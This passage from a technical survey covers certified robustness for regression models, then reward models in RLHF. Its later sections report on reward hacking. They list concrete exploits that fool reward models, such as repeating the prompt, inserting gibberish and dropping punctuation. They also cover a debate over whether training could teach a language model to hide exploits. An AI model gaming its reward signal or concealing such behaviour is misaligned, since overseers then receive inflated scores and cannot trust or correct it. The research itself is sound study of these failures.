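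This score uses a fixed target, which is reasonable because such small pixel changes don't move the object. The results for the detector YOLOv3 were weak. Smoothing lowered its average precision, a score that falls with missed objects and false boxes, from 48.7% to 31.9% before any attack, and the guaranteed value under attack was 4.2%. An actual attack reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the guarantee is loose, but their attack may also have been weak, since it estimated each gradient from five noisy samples.

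Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, ask the user for an accepted range of outputs and a probability P. If a noisy output at x falls in the range with probability at least p_A, then a noisy output at x' does so with probability at least P, for every change up to

R = σ × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and P = 0.8, the radius is 0.74. The proof treats "inside the range" and "outside the range" as two classes, and when P = 0.5 the formula is the same as for a two-label classifier. The method thus gives the regressor a class boundary, which the user has to choose.

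The accepted range in RS-Reg is centred on a value y, which the 2024 paper sets to the base model's output f(x). Later descriptions differ on whether y is this output or the true target. The proof works for both because it only requires that the range not depend on the noise samples. Researchers with test data can centre the range on the true target to bound the fixed-target error. If the target is unknown, the range has to be centred on f(x), and the certificate then limits only the distance from the base model's output.

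The RS-Reg formula covers a single noisy run of the network. An average of many runs is harder to certify, because one extreme output can push the average out of the range. For outputs with known limits, RS-Reg offers a certificate for averages if the user accepts a wider range. In a test on a network that estimates a camera's position from a photograph, the tolerance grew from 5 metres to 15. Averaging reduced the position error but gave smaller certified radii than the base model.

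*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues) removes the need for known limits by discarding a fraction α of the noisy outputs at each end before averaging. With α = 0, this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median. Suppose each of 50 noisy outputs has a 90% chance of falling in the accepted range. An untrimmed average is certain to be in the range only if all 50 outputs are, and the probability of that is 0.5%. If 20% are trimmed from each end, the average is certain to be in the range even when up to 10 outputs fall outside it, and the probability rises to 99%. Trimming also increases the radius, because individual outputs need to fall in the range less often. With α = 0.49 and many samples, a rate of just over 51% is enough, so the radius in the earlier example grows from 0.74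 to about 1.15.

On the same camera task, α-smoothing achieved about the same certified errors as RS-Reg without widening the 5-metre tolerance. These are median position errors, with 1.5 metres added for every image whose radius is too small. The certificate permits a deviation of 5 metres, so an attack could cause a larger error than the reported one even on an image that passes.

α-smoothing also centres the accepted range on the base model's output f(x), although the user deploys the trimmed average. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, object to this mismatch. Moving the range so that it surrounds the deployed output would invalidate the proof, because the same random samples would then determine both the range and the number of outputs inside it.

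### Using the variance and the gradient

Zhang and Frank instead certify the distance between g(x') and g(x), so the tolerance is centred on the deployed model's output. They also use more information than RS-Reg and α-smoothing, which count how many noisy outputs fall within the range but don't measure how far away the others are. Zhang and Frank start with the variance C of the noisy outputs at x.

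For each noisy copy, let w be its probability density in the cloud around x' divided by its density in the cloud around x. The average of w over the cloud around x is 1, so

g(x') − g(x) = average of (f − g(x)) × (w − 1).

An average of products can't exceed the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. For f − g(x), that size is √C. For w − 1, it is √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1) when x' is at distance R. The output can therefore move by at most √C × √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1). Setting this equal to the tolerance and solving for R gives

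R = σ√log(1 + ε²/C),

where log is the natural logarithm. With σ = 0.5, C = 4 and a tolerance of 2, the radius is 0.5 × √(log 2), or about 0.42.

The bound gets tighter if the user also knows G, the length of the gradient of g at x. The largest possible movement is then

√(C − σ²G²) × √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R × G.

The last term is the movement that the gradient predicts, and the rest allows for curvature. With G = 1, the movement at the old radius of 0.42 is at most 1.49 instead of 2. The certified radius is the R at which the formula reaches 2, about 0.48 by numerical search.

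Knowing the gradient helps because the variance-only formula has to cover the worst-case gradient, which in this example has a length of about 3.3. A steeper gradient can even give a larger radius. The steepest gradient that a variance of 4 permits is G = 4, and f must then be a straight line, so there is no curvature to allow for and the radius is 2/4 = 0.5. The noisy runs that give the variance also give an estimate of the gradient, which is the average of f(x + e) × e over the samples, divided by σ².

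### Rotated digits and ages

Zhang and Frank tested the method on a network that predicts the rotation of handwritten digits with an average error of 4.5 degrees. They used 100 test digits, 10,000 noisy copies of each, and a tolerance of 10 degrees. Angles have a largest and smallest value, so Zhang and Frank added this range to the variance and the gradient. The table shows the average certified radius at each method's best noise level. The other columns give the share of digits that had at least the stated radius and a prediction within 10 degrees of the true angle.

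| Method | Average radius | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-smoothing | 0.120 | 80% | 65% | 39% | 7% | 0% |
| Variance and range | 0.090 | 81% | 57% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Variance, gradient and range | 0.210 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 54% | 5% |

Without the gradient, the new method did worse than α-smoothing on average. With the gradient, its average radius was 1.76 times that of α-smoothing, and its radius was larger on 94 of the 100 digits. α-smoothing gave no radius for 6 digits and certified none at noise levels of 0.5 and above. This is partly because it centres the tolerance on the base model's prediction for the clean picture, and under heavy noise few outputs stay within 10 degrees of that prediction.

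The results are not strictly comparable. For α-smoothing, the 90% success probability in these tests is the chance that the output falls in the accepted range, while for Zhang and Frank it is the statistical confidence in their estimates. The radii are also small. A change of size 0.21 spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit image alters each pixel by 0.0075, about two steps on the 8-bit brightness scale.

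To check the certificates, Zhang and Frank attacked the smoothed network with PGD at σ = 0.5. The attack broke the tolerance on 82 digits, and the change it needed was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. On the other 18, the search reached its limit of 5 without breaking the tolerance. For two of the 82, however, PGD succeeded at 39% and 65% of the certified radius. The method estimates variance and gradient from samples, and its confidence intervals are exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Two failures in 100 are consistent with the 95% confidence level, but a user can't tell which certificates are false.

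The task in a second test was to estimate age from 100 photographs of faces, with a tolerance of 6 years. The average radius was 2.15 with the gradient, 1.65 without it and 0.82 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing on 59 of the photographs. The base network's average error on these photographs was 6.7 years, larger than the tolerance even without an attack. A certificate centred on the model's output doesn't take this error into account.

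### Flat models and steep truths

A model that always outputs the same number does not vary under noise, so its certified radius is unlimited at any tolerance. Averaging over the noise leaves a linear function unchanged, so the perfect model of f* = 3x₁ has a radius of only 0.083 at a tolerance of 0.25. If the true slope were 30, the radius would be 0.0083. Like the stability penalties that some researchers add to training, these certificates favour flat functions.

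A strong certificate can prove that a model is wrong. If a model is correct at x and its output provably changes by at most 0.1 within the radius, while the correct answer changes by up to 0.3, the model must be wrong by at least 0.2 somewhere within the radius. Jacobsen and colleagues found their invariance-based examples within the same norm limit that researchers had used to train the classifiers to be robust.

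Smoothing can also introduce errors. A test function in RS-Reg contains the wave 10 sin(2x₁). Averaging over the noise used there, σ = 0.23, reduces the height of the wave from 10 to 9.0. With σ = 0.5, the height would fall to 6.1, so a base model that had learned the wave perfectly would be wrong by up to 3.9 after smoothing. In the age test, every method got its largest radii from the strongest noise, with a standard deviation of 0.75 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, although stronger noise made the age estimates less accurate. Some of the increase in radius may occur because the model depends less on the photograph.

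### From output change to moved-target error

A user who knows how far the correct answer can move can turn a certificate into a bound on the moved-target error. By the triangle inequality, for every x' within the radius,

|g(x') − f*(x')| ≤ ε + |g(x) − f*(x)| + target movement.

The middle term is the deployed model's ordinary error at x, and a known Lipschitz constant for f* would limit the last term.

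In the digit test, 95 of the 100 predictions were within 10 degrees of the truth and had a radius of at least 0.15. If turning a digit by one degree changes about 100 pixels by about 0.05 each, that turn has an L2 size of 0.5, so a budget of 0.15 allows a turn of about 0.3 degrees. The moved-target error is then at most 10 + 10 + 0.3 = 20.3 degrees, of which the target's movement is only a small part. The movement matters more in the earlier example of the house with 13 features, where an L2 radius of 0.1 can move the correct price by 0.1 × √13 × $5,000, or about $1,800. With a tolerance of $2,000, this nearly doubles the bound.

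The bound must cover cases where the output moves in the opposite direction to the correct answer, as it does in the reversed model. For a perfect model of f* = 3x₁ and a radius of 0.1, the bound is therefore 0.6, although the model's error is zero.

An evaluator who can compute f* could certify the model's error by applying the formulas to the difference f − f*. For the perfect model, this difference is zero everywhere and the radius is unlimited. For the constant model, the difference changes as fast as f* does. The guarantee would apply to the error averaged over the noise and would require computing f* at every noisy copy of the input. Ten thousand runs of the heat-exchanger simulation that Roy and colleagues used would take more than 300 days on one machine.

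### Intervals that contain the target

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee about the true target without needing to know f*. In its simplest form, the method measures the model's errors on held-back examples with known targets and finds the size Q that about 90% of these errors don't exceed. For a new input, a program called a verifier computes a lower and an upper limit on the network's output over the whole perturbation set. The method then reports an interval that extends Q beyond both limits. If the limits are 9.6 and 10.5 and Q is 2, the interval runs from 7.6 to 12.5.

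This interval contains the target of the original input with at least 90% probability, whichever permitted change the attacker made. The probability is an average over inputs, so the interval may contain the target less often for some kinds of input. In tests on regression tasks from reinforcement learning, the intervals contained the target at least as often as guaranteed.

A constant model gains much less from this guarantee. Its output never changes, but its errors on the held-back examples are large, so Q is large and the interval is too wide to be useful. The guarantee still concerns the target for the original input, which is appropriate when the attacker has only falsified the record. If the attacker has changed the object itself and the correct answer can have moved by up to T, the user has to extend the interval by T at each end.

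## Reward models as regressors under optimisation pressure

A reward model is a regressor that reads a prompt and a language model's answer and outputs one number, a score for how good the answer is. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. With x for the prompt, y for the answer and r for the reward model, this last stage maximises

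average of r(x, y) − β × (KL divergence from the original language model).

The KL divergence measures how far the language model's answer probabilities have drifted since training began, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The penalty is similar to the budget ε in an attack on an image, except that it limits the average drift rather than the distance between one answer and another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) accordingly treats the language model in training as an adversary of the reward model.

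This can happen without anyone intending an attack. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer samples 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is on average about 3.3 above the mean, and half of the excess is error, because choosing high scores selects overrated answers along with good ones. Researchers call it reward hacking when scores keep rising while quality stalls or falls. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small language model's answers beat human-written ones 37.8% of the time before reinforcement learning and only 26.9% afterwards, as judged by a larger reward model in place of people. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) looks for the same divergence in mathematics, where the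 share of problems solved gives an independent check on the score.

### When a small edit changes the right score

One maths problem in RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, concerns a right-angled triangle with another angle of 14 degrees, so the remaining angle is 76 degrees. Changing "76" to "90" in a correct answer alters only two characters, but it makes the answer wrong and should lower its score sharply. Replacing a word with a synonym alters more characters and should barely change the score. The number of edited characters is therefore a poor guide to how much the score should change.

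An edit can preserve an answer's meaning and still justify a different score. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of wrapping an answer in quotation marks, which keeps the meaning but arguably makes the style worse. An edited answer is a new answer rather than a false record of the old one, so the right measure is the moved-target error, which compares the model's score with the new answer's true score, but nobody has that true score.

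### Scores without a zero point

The usual way of training reward models makes the true score harder still to pin down. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe as standard, the probability that a person prefers answer y₀ to answer y₁ is

P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))).

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, so it can only learn differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt fits the data equally well. There is then no absolute error |r − r*| to put a bound on, because r*, the true score, has no fixed level either. (Reward models trained on numerical ratings are an exception, since the ratings supply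 a scale.)

An evaluator could still compare the difference between two scores with the true difference, but that needs the true difference and a tolerance. Most researchers ask only whether the better answer gets the higher score. This is a yes-or-no test, like a classifier's label. The scores in this table are invented:

| Version of the two answers | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Predicted preference for the correct one |
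|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Both in quotation marks | 0.5 | −0.5 | 73% |
| Both paraphrased | 0.8 | 1.1 | 43% |

The quotation marks lower both scores by 1.5, so the ranking doesn't change. The paraphrase lowers the correct answer's score by 1.2 but raises the other answer's score by 0.1, and the ranking flips. An evaluator who looked only at the change in the correct answer's score would judge the quotation marks the more damaging edit.

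A ranking test also removes the advantage a constant model has under measures of output change, because it gives every answer the same score and so can't rank them. The test usually restores truth proximity too, since a small edit can change the true scores of two answers without changing which is better. The exception is a pair of answers with nearly equal true scores, which is like an image near a class boundary.

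### Rewriting both answers

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, reWordBench, by applying 28 kinds of edit to the pairs in RewardBench. They expect a reward model to prefer the same answer before and after each edit. Some edits add typing errors or paraphrase the text. Others exploit quirks of the data. In the mathematics problems, the correct answer always appears in a LaTeX box and the wrong one under an "Answer" heading, so one edit swaps the two formats. This swap reduced one leading reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Across ten leading models, many edits pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven that output scores directly, the model that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 edits.

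To make a reward model more stable, Wu and colleagues generated a paraphrase ỹ of each training answer y and minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + 10 × (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where s is a human rating. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Category | Standard, original | Standard, rewritten | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
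| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The drop in accuracy shrank in every category, but on safety the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate both before and after rewriting, so the smaller drop there was not an improvement. The gains elsewhere carried over to selecting answers. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, a language model acting as judge preferred the paraphrase-trained model's choices in up to 59% of cases.

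reWordBench uses the original ranking in place of the true score, assuming that the edit preserves it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which reruns the benchmark on other reward models, also calls the edits "innocuous changes", but some fit that description less well than others. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. Another edit adds the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of faulty code. The code runs as before, but a programmer could reasonably object to correct code with "bad" written on every line. The training penalty makes a stronger assumption than the benchmark, because it requires the score itself to stay the same. If a paraphrase is clumsier than the original, the penalty discourages the reward model from giving it a lower score.

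Tamber and colleagues search for edits over up to 512 steps instead of fixing them in advance. They start from an answer people rejected and count a success when the edited version outscores the preferred answer. Against an ordinary reward model, simple changes to characters and words succeeded 93.3% of the time. Paraphrase training reduced this only to 92.7%, although the attack needed more steps. Combining four other kinds of adversarial training reduced it to 62.7%. Swaps that a language model proposed as plausible in context still succeeded 97% of the time against the model trained with this combination.

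This test assumes that a rejected answer remains worse however much the search edits it. That assumption is safe for misspellings but less safe for dozens of plausible word swaps, all chosen because they raise the score. If the reward model has learned anything about quality, some of those swaps should improve the answer, and the test counts these improvements towards a successful attack.

Another of their tests inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counts any increase in the score as an error. This test requires less knowledge of the correct score, because it assumes only that the score shouldn't rise, not how far it should fall. The matching training penalty applies only when the score rises, so unlike the paraphrase penalty, it lets the reward model give the altered answer a lower score. Combined training reduced the success rate of these insertions from 2.33% to 0.03%.

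*HARVE* (2026) also relies on knowing which answer is worse. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs, each matching a good answer with one that exploits a known weakness of reward models. Eight reward models failed badly on some of the 13 types of weakness. Its remedy finds directions in the model's internal features that distinguish the exploitative answers, and makes the final layer ignore those directions. The reward model kept its general ability in the experiments, but ignoring a direction such as "long and confident" could also discard real information about quality.

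### Looking for answers that other models doubt

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, drop the requirement that an attack be a small edit. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers from scratch that one reward model, r₁, scores highly and a second, r₂, scores poorly:

1. If r₁ scores the answer above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt, the attacker receives r₁ − λr₂, with λ between 8 and 12.
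2. Otherwise the attacker receives r₁ minus a large constant, which is always worse.
3. The researchers keep answers on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
4. They pair about 1,000 of these with ordinary answers, label the ordinary answer as better, and train a new reward model from the beginning.

An attack succeeds if r₁ prefers the attacker's answer while a judge prefers the other answer. The table shows success rates against three leading reward models, as judged by three kinds of judge.

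| Reward model under attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The weaknesses were crude. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. After two rounds of training on such answers, the attack no longer worked. A language model could then train against the new reward model for two to three times as many steps before its answers got worse. The whole process took 672 hours of GPU time instead of 224.

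Adv-RM uses the second reward model's disagreement with the first as a proxy for a low true score. Bukharin and colleagues tested this proxy with a third model as the reference. On ordinary answers, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05), but on the attacker's answers the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning only when it is strong. If both reward models overrate the same answer, the search never finds it. Attacks on groups of molecular networks can miss shared errors for the same reason. If the second model underrates a good but unusual answer, step 4 trains the new reward model to reject it.

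The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can also be wrong. Attacks on Llama-Nemotron succeed 24% of the time according to language-model judges and 83% according to humans. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks also fool language-model judges, which would make the rates measured with those judges too low. In their simulated experiments, they used Llama-Nemotron as the source of true scores, although their attack had succeeded against it in most human comparisons.

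### Errors that leave the ranking intact

During training, many algorithms sample several answers to a prompt and subtract the group's average score from each answer's score to get its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting the average cancels the arbitrary constant in the scores, but it doesn't remove errors in the gaps between scores. Suppose four answers should score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average is 2.5, so the third answer has an advantage of +0.5. If the reward model gives the fourth answer 8 instead of 4, the average rises to 3.5 and the third answer's advantage becomes −0.5. Training then makes the third answer less likely instead of more likely, even though the reward model still ranks all four answers correctly.

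Ono and colleagues therefore test the sign of the advantage instead of the ranking. They calculate how much the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the sign:

radius = |advantage| / (distance of the answer's features from the group's average features).

One method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is an allowance for error in the weights. With ε = 0.1, an answer with an advantage of 0.6 and a feature distance of 3 has a radius of 0.6/3 = 0.2, which halves its influence on training. An answer with an advantage of 0.2 and a distance of 4 has a radius of 0.2/4 = 0.05, which reverses its influence.

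In summarisation with a small model, this raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 21% to 60%. With another small model it made no difference, and a rival method did better. The radius depends on how firm the reward model's score is rather than on the true score, so an answer that the reward model overrates by a wide margin can look trustworthy. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that their method targets only the sign, and that an error in magnitude on one answer can flip the signs of others. With a very weak KL penalty, the method failed to prevent reward hacking.

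### Robust reward models or fresh feedback

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by Gleave and McLean for the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that this weakness threatens many plans for making advanced AI safe, because they often use one AI system to train or check another. When the helper provides the training signal, the main system learns to exploit the helper as part of its training. Greater ability does not seem to fix the problem, since an attack beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, in 97% of games. People can correct a reward model during training, but the language model may find new exploits faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool those people too.

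A critic replied under the post that ordinary RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model. As the language model starts to exploit an error, the overrated answers appear among those people compare, and the next version of the reward model learns to score them lower. The reward model only has to be accurate for answers the current language model is likely to write, and only until the next batch of feedback. On this view, poor robustness means developers need more human comparisons, and larger models have tended to need fewer. Whether people can recognise bad answers is a separate problem, though the method depends on it.

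Gleave accepted much of this, and later agreed that for standard RLHF with repeated feedback the main issue is how much human data it needs. But he thought the amount could be enormous if people had to correct most exploits one by one. Years of deliberate adversarial training had not made models robust, and he saw no reason for the accidental kind in RLHF to do better. He also worried that if training rewards bad behaviour for a while, later corrections might teach the language model to hide the behaviour rather than stop it. The critic doubted that occasional rewards for exploiting a reward model would have such serious effects.

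Wolf and colleagues tested the feedback side of the argument in 2025. They ran four rounds of RLHF, and in each round a large reward model, standing in for people, compared the latest language model's answers. Reward hacking decreased from round to round, especially when each new reward model trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little reward hacking remained after the fourth. Restarting the language model from its original state each round worked reliably, while continuing from a later version often failed to undo early damage. Gleave had suggested a similar approach in the discussion, returning the language model to an earlier version whenever people find that it has exploited the reward model.

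These results favour the critic on the main point, since fresh feedback accounted for most of the improvement without any special robustness training. They also partly support Gleave's concern that early exploits leave lasting effects, although the language model had only 410 million parameters and the experiment did not test whether it was hiding anything. The simulated judge also supplied the true scores, so no answer could fool the judge and still count as bad. The experiment therefore did not test the case where people themselves prefer the worse answer, and both sides agree that feedback would fail there.
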